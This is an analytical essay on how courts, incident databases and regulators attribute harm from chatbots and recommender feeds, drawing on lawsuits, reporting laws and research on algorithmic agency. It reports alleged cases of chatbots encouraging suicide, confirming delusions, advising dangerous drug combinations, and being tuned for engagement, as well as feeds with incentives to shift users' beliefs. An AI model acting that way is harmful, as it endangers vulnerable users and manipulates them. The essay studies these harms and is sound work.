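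Other people's logs may help too. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, so that one judge could manage them together. The petition to group the first eight cases stressed their similarities. All eight involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, and the plaintiffs all blamed its memory, humanlike manner, flattery, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations. If the same kind of reply turns up in a dozen logs, OpenAI will find it harder to call any one of them a freak result. But like the 19 logs from people who reported harm, these logs would not show how often GPT-4o hurts people, however similar they were.

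The plaintiffs' argument that their cases are alike also makes those cases more similar to the feed suits. The petition estimates that trial preparation will require testimony from at least 20 company employees and 15 experts, and terabytes of electronic records. Most of that work would concern what OpenAI built and knew rather than what its chatbot said to one user. The Raines' lawyers opposed grouping the cases, while OpenAI supported it.

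### Speech, service or product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced an early ruling on whether such claims can proceed. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Her complaint includes screenshots in which he tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and it appears to encourage them.

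Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. According to ABA Journal, it compared the case to a 1980s suit that blamed the singer Ozzy Osbourne for a listener's suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the claims for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that "words strung together by an LLM" were protected speech. Her wording left the company free to raise the question again with more evidence.

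Accounts of the ruling differ on whether a chatbot is a product. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) says Conway treated it as one because the claims concerned particular design features, while Mondaq says the question remained open. Both descriptions fit a ruling at this early stage, when a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The National Law Review article says this issue could decide those cases, but that seems too strong. A court that agreed with OpenAI would probably dismiss the strict-liability claims, but the negligence claims could continue because a service provider can also be negligent.

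The reason for the ruling matters more than the "product" label. If a chatbot counts as a product because of its features, a plaintiff has to connect even the worst sentence in the log to a feature, such as a human-sounding persona or a missing safeguard. K.G.M. had to make a similar argument about scrolling and autoplay, for a different legal reason.

The parties settled by the end of January 2026, before the court considered whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. Conway's ruling reflects one trial judge's view of the law and doesn't bind courts in California.

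### Drug advice, philosophy and a shooting

How much a transcript can prove depends on what had to happen between the chatbot's reply and the injury. Three suits against OpenAI differ in this respect.

Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about combining drugs and that it encouraged him to take a particular medicine for nausea caused by another substance, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). They attribute his death to the combination of the two with alcohol.

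The causal chain is short if, as alleged, ChatGPT recommended a combination and Nelson died from taking it. The log can show what ChatGPT advised, and a toxicologist can determine what was in his blood and whether it was lethal. Doctors could likewise identify the poison in the Seattle bromide case. But Nelson was already using drugs and might have tried the combination anyway, and a jury would also want to know whether ChatGPT had been told about the alcohol.

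Nelson's log may also allow a comparison between models, which Raine's does not. His parents say that an earlier version of ChatGPT refused to help him with drugs and warned him of the risks, and that the answers changed after GPT-4o arrived in 2024. Such a change, for the same user asking about the same subject, suggests that the model's design made the difference. The evidence would be stronger if he had asked both models in the same words, with the same stored notes about him. OpenAI says that the version he used is no longer available.

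The Nelson complaint also invokes a California law, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't defend itself by saying that the model came up with the advice on its own. According to the complaint, this holds however "uncontrolled, rebellious, free-spirited, libertine, stochastic, or autonomous" the system may be. "Stochastic" means partly random, which all chatbots are.

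The rule mostly settles who is responsible for the output. A company can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or say that the user or someone else was partly to blame. In a negligence claim, it could also argue that even a careful company's model will sometimes give a bad reply. Nelson died before the law took effect, so a court may have to decide whether it applies to his case.

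The alleged chain of events is much longer in the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father sued in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations that filed the suit, says that over three months ChatGPT led Mathias "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It also says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

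Nobody has pointed to a single reply as the cause of the harm. Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. This shows what Mathias and ChatGPT discussed, but not that the discussion harmed him, since many 15-year-olds read Greek philosophy and stay well. The log records who first mentioned these ideas, so it can be used to test the claim that ChatGPT raised them unprompted, but not to determine how Mathias would have thought about suffering that spring if he had found them in a library book.

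The lack of any other known cause helps the family, since it removes the explanation that OpenAI relies on in Raine. But it does not prove that no other cause existed. A teenager can hide distress from his parents and the police, and in this case the chat log may be the fullest record of his private thoughts.

The Florida State University case involves a crime committed by someone other than the victim. A gunman killed people at the university in April 2025, and the family of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack. In September, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI mainly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting.

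The victims had no part in the conversation. Their families have to show that the replies changed what the gunman did, and that OpenAI owed a duty of care to people who may never have used its product. Courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. A transcript is relevant to foreseeability because it records what the gunman typed, but it doesn't show whether any employee read it.

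That gap matters in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" before the attack. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that new suits in September alleged that public-relations officials had overruled the safety team's recommendation to tell the authorities. OpenAI disputes this. The best evidence on this would be emails and meeting notes. The families would also have to show that the police would probably have prevented the attack if they had been told.

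A single chat log can raise two separate questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to throw out the federal suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the chatbot caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his. For example, a reply that made Soelberg afraid of his mother might explain the killing much better than the suicide.

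### Getting the log into evidence

Colin can download his own conversations, but the family of someone who has died needs an unlocked device, a password, or the company's cooperation, and may need a court order. According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if the family had not searched Adam's devices. Some families presumably fail at this step and never learn that there was anything to sue over. In the Soelberg case, OpenAI allegedly refused to give an estate the full logs.

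The party who offers a log must then authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence that it is what they claim it is. Screenshots are easy to crop or fake, so the usual check is to compare them with the official export or the company's stored copy. In Raine, authenticity seems unlikely to be the main dispute, because OpenAI gave the court the transcripts and relies on them in its arguments. Authentication establishes that Adam typed certain words about his past, but not that those words were true.

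A case can fail before it starts if the user's chats have been deleted. A company must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but it may not know that a user has died until someone tells it, and by then any chats the user deleted may be gone. A careful lawyer would also ask the company to keep the model, the hidden instructions and the stored notes, since nobody can fairly replay the conversations without them.

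The February 2026 order in the San Francisco proceedings paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. It also barred motions about disclosure in the meantime, though the two sides still had to discuss any disputes about evidence already requested.

A company that defends itself with a user's whole chat log also exposes private material, since someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day may write about relatives, friends, sex and illness. OpenAI filed Adam's transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. In December 2025, it reported that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. Sealing protects Adam's privacy, but it prevents outsiders, unlike the judge and each side's experts, from checking OpenAI's claim about what a "full reading" shows or the family's selection of excerpts.

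In cases like the Florida State one, the conversation belongs to the attacker, and the victims' families may depend on what the police recover. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026) notes that investigators now look for evidence in chatbot conversations, much as they used to do with web searches.

### Eight states sue over all users at once

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and Kentucky had sued Character Technologies in January. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the eight suits as coordinated and say they share long passages. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT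 was safe when it was not.

The states list harms that individual users might recognise, including dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide or violence. They also complain of bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking, which few individuals would sue over. They cite the models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to make users dependent, and they accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) summarise the states' case as a claim that OpenAI marketed its product as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. OpenAI says that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry.

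Bernard and Hendrix see similarities between the claims about dependence and children's data and the states' earlier campaign against Meta. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, a claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said, what it knew, and whether the difference mattered to consumers. A state can win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

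Transcripts have a smaller role in a case about safety claims. One terrible conversation disproves a promise that ChatGPT never gives dangerous advice, but not a claim that it is generally safe, which depends on how often things go wrong. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT has 1.2 million suicidal users in a week. If each had one conversation and ChatGPT handled 99.9% of them well, about 1,200 a week would go badly. The states could present many transcripts, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that failures were rare. A judge would have to decide whether parents who were told ChatGPT was safe would have wanted to know about the 1,200 failures.

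Hayden Miller, a litigator writing in the Bloomberg Law article, expects suits over single deaths to give way to mass litigation, as happened with opioids. States, towns and tribes brought more than 3,000 opioid cases, often claiming public nuisance to avoid the problems of proof in product-liability claims. These governments sued over the total harm even though addicted patients, like chatbot users, had individual records, in their case prescriptions with names and dates.

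## How incident reporting handles the two kinds of harm

Lawsuits cover only the injuries that somebody has the money, evidence and will to pursue. Filing an incident report takes much less. The report is a short account of something that went wrong, which a company, victim or bystander sends to a regulator or public database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for these reports such as preventing repeat incidents, spotting new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance. None of these uses requires proof that would satisfy a jury, so incident reports could in principle cover harms that lawsuits miss.

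Two invented cases illustrate the two kinds of harm. In one, a 19-year-old dies by suicide, and his family finds a chat log in which the chatbot encouraged him. In the other, a feed raises self-harm among its million teenage users by 10%, so hospitals treat 2,200 of them in a year instead of 2,000. Across all the hospitals, that is about six cases a day instead of five and a half. No doctor would notice the difference, even though 200 more teenagers were hurt because of the feed.

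### What counts as an incident

The term "AI incident" still had no agreed definition in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*. Two of the main definitions differ on whether a harm has to be an event.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news stories, court filings and other documents about harm from AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to answer before they create a record: whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate.

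To assess causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This question is close to the but-for test, and nobody could answer it with confidence about the 19-year-old. But the database records allegations without ruling on them, so a credible news story or a court complaint is enough if the record includes a word like "allegedly".

The rise in self-harm fails the first question. If a study reports a pattern without identifying individual cases, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file it as an "issue" rather than an incident. The distinction has caused problems for years. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called the database's definition "eventy" and described a backlog of submissions that did not fit it.

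The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a looser definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to a person or group, including harm to mental health. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. A feed that injures 200 teenagers over a year could reasonably count as a circumstance that harms a group.

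The OECD's reporting form could also accommodate the rise in self-harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields, of which only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the name of the system and the people affected are optional. Someone reporting the rise could select "contributing factor", "psychological" and "children", choose recommenders as the type of system, and attach a study.

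An incident report doesn't strictly need a date or a named victim. In practice, though, the OECD has filled its public monitor with news articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Perset and colleagues describe plans to let people submit reports directly. Until that happens, the rise in self-harm will enter the monitor only if there is a study of it and a journalist writes about that study.

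### One death after a conversation

The 19-year-old's death meets the database's definition of an incident and the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which includes the death of one person. Neither organisation can make a company report it. Governments can require companies to report incidents, but most of their rules would not cover this death.

*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act sounds like the most suitable reporting rule, but it does not cover ordinary chatbots. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or that banks use to decide who gets a loan. A company must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the company must report as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause. The rule formally took effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*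 (2026) has postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so the rule probably applies to few systems for now.

Until a company has told the authorities, Article 73 bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This would be valuable in chatbot cases because it would keep the original model available for replaying a transcript, but the rule does not protect families suing over ordinary chatbots. The 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep data and documents if the company built both the chatbot and its underlying model, but the office must issue the order before the company deletes them.

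A different part of EU law does cover the death. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was, or was reasonably likely to have been, directly or indirectly involved. It has 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health, which would probably include the harm that put Colin in hospital.

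A chat log contains nearly everything the code requires in an incident report. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events and the model's part in it. Later reports must describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that the user got around. The final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the problem.

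The code gives no percentage for "reasonable likelihood". In the earlier worked example, finding encouragement in the log raised the chance that the chatbot had caused an injury from 9% to between 29% and 67%. A developer could argue that 9% is too low to require a report, but would find it hard to argue the same about 29%, even though a plaintiff would lose in court at 29%. The transcript can therefore make a death reportable without proving that the chatbot caused it.

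The code has two large gaps. First, the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so a smaller firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model may have no duty under it. Second, the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement, and a death can be hard to notice because the user stops logging in, as do millions of users who have lost interest. The code tells developers to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so a newspaper story may well prompt the official report.

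American state laws on advanced AI address much larger events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

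A single death can count as a reportable incident under SB 53 if it results from the theft of a model or from "loss of control" of one. The argument that OpenAI has lost control of a chatbot that encourages suicide against its instructions seems weak, because the company can still change the model or switch it off. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concerns catastrophic risks and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The 19-year-old's death would almost certainly fall outside both laws.

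| Scheme | What triggers a report | Link between system and harm | Deadline | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A specific event with harm or a near miss | AI probably made a difference; an allegation is enough | None | Anyone, using public documents |
| OECD framework | An event, circumstance or series of events with harm | Direct or indirect | None | Designed for anyone |
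| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk system | Established or reasonably likely; suspicion is enough for a death | 15 days, or 10 for a death | The system's provider |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm involving one of the most advanced models | Direct or indirect, established or reasonably likely | 15 days for harm to health, 10 for a death | The model's developer |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, among others | The harm must result from one of the listed events | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer; the public may also report |
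| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | Large developers |

SB 53 would not cover the rise in self-harm either, because the 200 injuries, though four times its threshold of 50, happen one at a time over a year rather than in a single incident. The EU's code doesn't apply because a model that only ranks posts is not a general-purpose model. Feeds are also not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

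The wording of the code would allow a developer to report the same rise in self-harm if a general-purpose chatbot caused it. A report may name an "affected group" instead of a victim and give approximate dates, and it must include any relevant patterns the developer has noticed in its monitoring. But the developer would first have to suspect the link, and it can see conversations but not hospital admissions.

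### Reports about whole populations

Two other laws require companies to report on their users as a whole. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year what risks their services create, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute, take steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also publish reports on the results.

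A platform would therefore have to discuss self-harm among teenagers even if nobody could name an injured teenager. But the company writes the assessment, and the law doesn't require it to estimate how many people its feed has injured. A company could acknowledge that some videos may distress vulnerable teenagers and describe its filters and parental controls without telling readers whether the feed had caused no extra injuries, 200 or 2,000.

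The act's data access rules could help approved researchers produce that number. The researchers would also need health records, because the platform has no record of who went to hospital.

California's SB 243 takes a similar approach to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The reports may not contain information that identifies a user.

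The number of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 10 million users, and one reports 100,000 referrals while the other reports 10,000. The first company's users may be in more distress, its software may be better at recognising distress, or it may be sending the hotline number to many users who aren't in distress. Regulators who treat a high number as a bad sign would encourage companies to refer fewer people.

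The count also leaves out what happened after each referral. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If SB 243 had been in force and had covered ChatGPT, which is debatable, the company's report would have included those referrals in its total without showing that he died.

| Scheme | The 19-year-old's death | The 10% rise in self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A public record of about a paragraph, with links to sources | An "issue", if someone publishes a study |
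| OECD monitor | A serious incident, if the press covers it | Fits the definition, but needs press coverage |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Nothing, for an ordinary chatbot | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | A report to the AI Office, later including the messages | Nothing, for a feed |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Almost certainly nothing | Nothing |
| SB 243 | Any referrals, added to a yearly total | Nothing, for a feed |
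| Digital Services Act | Nothing about him by name | A general risk, possibly with no number |

Even the schemes that record the death keep only part of the evidence. Atherton and McGregor recommend a description of about 500 characters. A reader would learn from it that a chatbot allegedly encouraged a young man, but probably not who raised the subject first or how often the chatbot had urged him to get help. The fuller report to the AI Office would contain those details, but the code does not require the developer to publish it.

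### Why the counts cannot rank chatbots against feeds

A researcher who compared chatbots and feeds by counting entries in a public database would probably conclude that chatbots are more dangerous. Suppose that over a year a chatbot injures 60 people and a feed injures 200. For one in three of the chatbot's victims, the family finds the log and tells a journalist or a lawyer. Only one in 100 of the feed's victims has evidence that would interest either. The database then holds 20 chatbot cases and two feed cases, so the chatbot looks ten times as harmful, although the feed injured more than three times as many people.

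The feed cases that are recorded as incidents are the well-documented ones. Atherton and McGregor accept a harmful ranking or recommendation as a possible cause of an incident, so the deaths of Molly Russell and Nylah Anderson could both qualify. If a teenager slowly became depressed over thousands of videos and the family never sued, an editor would have nothing to file.

Lawsuits add to the imbalance because a complaint contains names, dates and quotations that an editor can use directly. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach later articles and lawsuits to the original incident so that a famous case isn't counted 50 times, but this can't correct for cases that nobody wrote about. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. The OECD's monitor has a similar problem because,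 according to Perset and colleagues, it draws on established news outlets ranked by web traffic.

Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. One could cover K.G.M.'s injuries, and another might cover New Mexico's case against Meta, with its 75,000 violations.

The counts can also be too high, because many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot that had nothing to do with their deaths. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year among them. If one in 20 of these people had told ChatGPT about their distress, and ChatGPT had encouraged suicide in 3% of those conversations, there would be about 108 damaging transcripts a year even if ChatGPT had not caused any of the deaths.

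Given that calculation, a growing number of transcripts is weak evidence about the rate of harm. The calculation doesn't make the 108 replies acceptable, and chatbots could cause many more deaths than are reported. Publicity makes the counts even less reliable, because more families search a relative's phone after a well-known lawsuit, and reports rise even if injuries don't. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to use incident counts as safety rates unless they know how many people were exposed and can account for gaps in coverage.

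### What drug regulators do about this

Drug regulators have worked with the same kind of biased reports for decades. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects without having to prove that the drug caused them, and regulators treat the reports as leads. To decide which leads to follow, they often calculate a proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the share for all other drugs.

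The same calculation would work for chatbots. If 30 of the 100 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, and 40 of the 400 reports about all other chatbots do, the ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. Drug regulators often look more closely at a ratio of 2 or more. Publicity distorts this ratio less than it distorts a raw count, because doubling every kind of report about a chatbot would leave the ratio unchanged. News coverage specifically about delusions could still raise it.

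The ratio doesn't show how often users come to harm. Regulators need usage figures for that. A chatbot with 30 reports and 10 million users has three reports per million users. One with 10 reports and a million users has 10 per million, so it deserves attention first. Hours of use would be a better measure, since some people chat for five minutes a week and others for five hours a night. The companies have these figures, but none of the incident schemes described here requires them to publish the figures alongside the reports.

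Case reports reveal less about a product's harms when the injury is common without the product. Doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severe limb defects in the early 1960s from fairly few cases, because such defects were otherwise very rare. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people anyway, so no single heart attack could be traced to the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those on a placebo. Suicide, self-harm and psychosis are more like heart attacks than limb defects in this respect. Case reports may reveal that a chatbot gives a strange new kind of advice, but they are unlikely to reveal a 10% rise in self-harm.

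To detect a small rise in injuries across a population, researchers need a cohort study, which follows a large group of people and compares those with more and less exposure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2,000 to 2,200 injuries per million, the study would have to follow about 820,000 teenagers in each group for a year. Denmark has good national health registers but only about half a million teenagers, so researchers there would have to follow all of them for more than three years. They would also have to account for self-selection. A cohort study of chatbot users that included the logs of people who stayed well could supply the comparison figure missing in cases like Colin's.

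To learn who was injured, researchers would have to link each person's chat log or viewing history to their medical records, which would be a serious loss of privacy. Removing names from a chat log gives limited protection, because people describe their jobs, towns and families. In 2006, AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A viewing history contains less text but can still suggest that a teenager is gay, pregnant or depressed.

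Consent solves only part of this problem. Colin could agree to share his log, but it also contains private details about his sister and accusations against his neighbours, none of whom have consented. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse, which would bias the results. And if users believe that a researcher may read their conversations, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. That might protect a few of them from bad replies, but deprive others of the only place where they talk about their problems.

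Companies could reduce the exposure by giving researchers summaries instead of text, such as the number of messages Colin sent after midnight and the number of replies that endorsed a false belief. Researchers could analyse these alongside the medical records on a secure computer and take away only totals. But they would have to trust the company's software to recognise a false belief, and they could not read the exchange to see whether Colin or the chatbot had raised it first. SB 243 protects users more strictly by keeping all identifying information out of the reports, which also makes it impossible to find out what happened to the people who received a referral.

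## Whether agency explains the difference

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) warned in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that systems acting with less human direction could do harm that spreads across society and takes time to appear. Chatbots seem more agentic than feeds, yet some of their harms are easier to trace. This is at most weak evidence against the warning, because chatbots and feeds differ in much more than agency.

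### Four marks of agency

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics and consider a system more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination. They don't name a point at which software becomes an agent.

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
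- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

The paper's example is a literature review. A researcher using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

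They define a systemic harm as one that pervades society, and a delayed harm as one whose cause has no immediate effect. Each decision behind such a harm may seem unimportant even if the combined effect is destructive and hard to undo. They mention a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. A tenant whose rent rose by $40 a month could not easily show how much of the increase the algorithm caused.

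They also use social media as an example. They write that people speculate about its contribution to mental health problems, polarisation and fake news, and they cite evidence on both sides. They recommend caution because the platforms are so large, but add that many of these harms don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. They also grant that automated decision-making, such as software that decides who receives a public benefit, can often do similar diffuse and long-term harm. So even on their account, a system doesn't need much agency to do diffuse harm.

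### The objection from transcripts

The case against an agency-specific kind of harm runs as follows:

1. Chatbots are more agentic than feeds.
2. Harm from chatbots is easier to attribute than harm from feeds.
3. If agency by itself made harm diffuse and hard to attribute, harm from chatbots would be the harder of the two to attribute.
4. So agency does not by itself make harm diffuse or hard to attribute.

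If the premises are true, agency is not always enough to make harm diffuse. Agency may still make harm more diffuse than it would otherwise be, even when other factors outweigh its effect. Similarly, a group of smokers who run every day might outlive a group of non-smokers who never exercise, even though smoking shortens lives. Testing whether agency has this effect would require comparing systems that differ in agency and in little else.

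Transcripts support the claim that some chatbot harms, mainly those that follow specific advice, are easier to attribute than most feed harms. They don't support it for chatbot harm in general, because a transcript is much better evidence of who wrote what than of what caused the harm.

### Scoring four systems

Whether chatbots are more agentic than feeds depends on which chatbot and which feed are compared. The table scores four systems from 0 to 3 on each mark. The scores are rough judgements, since Chan and colleagues provide no scale.

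| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed with a fixed ranking formula | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Feed trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Chatbot that only converses | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Agent that acts on computers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A fixed formula such as X's has a precise objective, the weighted sum, so it rates high on goal-directedness. But people chose the weights, and each post's score doesn't take into account what the user will see next.

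Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the total reward from a series of actions. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, describe a feed trained this way at Pinterest. It gives each video a value that includes the videos likely to follow it in the same session:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current video, r₁ is the reward from the next one, and so on. Each reward is a weighted sum of predicted user reactions, much like X's score. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

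Suppose a video about how phone microphones work would earn a reward of 0.15 from Colin, and a football clip 0.21. A feed that maximizes only the current video's reward shows the football clip. But viewers similar to Colin go on to watch videos worth a total of 2.0 after the microphone video, and 1.5 after the football clip. If the discount reduces those later totals by 10%, the microphone video is worth 0.15 + 1.80 = 1.95 and the football clip 0.21 + 1.35 = 1.56, so a feed trained on total reward shows the microphone video.

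Chan and colleagues worry about this kind of feed in particular, because it has an incentive to change users' beliefs or preferences if changed users watch more. It could make Colin suspicious even if nobody at the company wanted that. The example also supports their view about attribution. Colin's exposure record would show a harmless explainer with a low score, and an investigator would need the model's estimates of his later viewing to learn why the feed chose it. More planning has made the choice harder to explain, without any change in the medium.

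In an online test on a video platform, people watched 15.81% more videos for over ten seconds with a feed trained by reinforcement learning than with the usual kind. Ben Ayed and colleagues say that most feeds still consider one step at a time and that large-scale use of reinforcement learning is still rare. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had deployed it by 2023. Both statements could be true, since these three companies may use it in some products while most feeds do not.

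Some companies try to plan beyond a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that estimates the long-run value of connecting a user with a particular creator. When the Chinese video app Kuaishou tested it on 20% of its users, average watch time rose by 0.131%, or about nine seconds a day for someone who watches two hours. The experiment easily measured this change across users, but no exposure record could reveal it in one person. Choosing a long-term goal is also difficult. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several signals because no single one fully captures long-term value to Pinterest's users.

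A chatbot scores highest on underspecification because nobody writes instructions for answering Colin's question about the clicking. Its goal depends on the company, and for the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, it can be much the same as a feed's. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) write in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta's models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". They selected training examples partly by predicting whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long tests, the best new models increased the depth of engagement by up to 19.4%.

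But chatbot training of this kind mostly rewards short-term reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot to earn heart reactions to individual replies. Users gave 28% more hearts to the version trained most heavily on them, though it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Models trained too heavily for hearts also learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to stay, but they warn that very long-term signals like staying are much harder to model. A chatbot trained on hearts is therefore less directed at what Colin does over a month than a feed trained to bring him back next week.

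The two feeds and the chatbot are hard to distinguish by directness of impact. No employee checks a video or a reply before Colin sees it, so all three affect him directly. They affect the rest of the world only through what he then does, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe ChatGPT-3.5's environment as "mediated". A feed with autoplay is arguably more direct than the chatbot, because the next video starts without any action from Colin, while most chatbots wait for his message.

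By these scores, the chatbot is more agentic than a fixed ranking formula and slightly less agentic than a feed trained by reinforcement learning. But if underspecification counts three times as much as the other marks, the chatbot scores higher than the reinforcement-learning feed, 14 to 13. Chan and colleagues give no weights that would settle the order.

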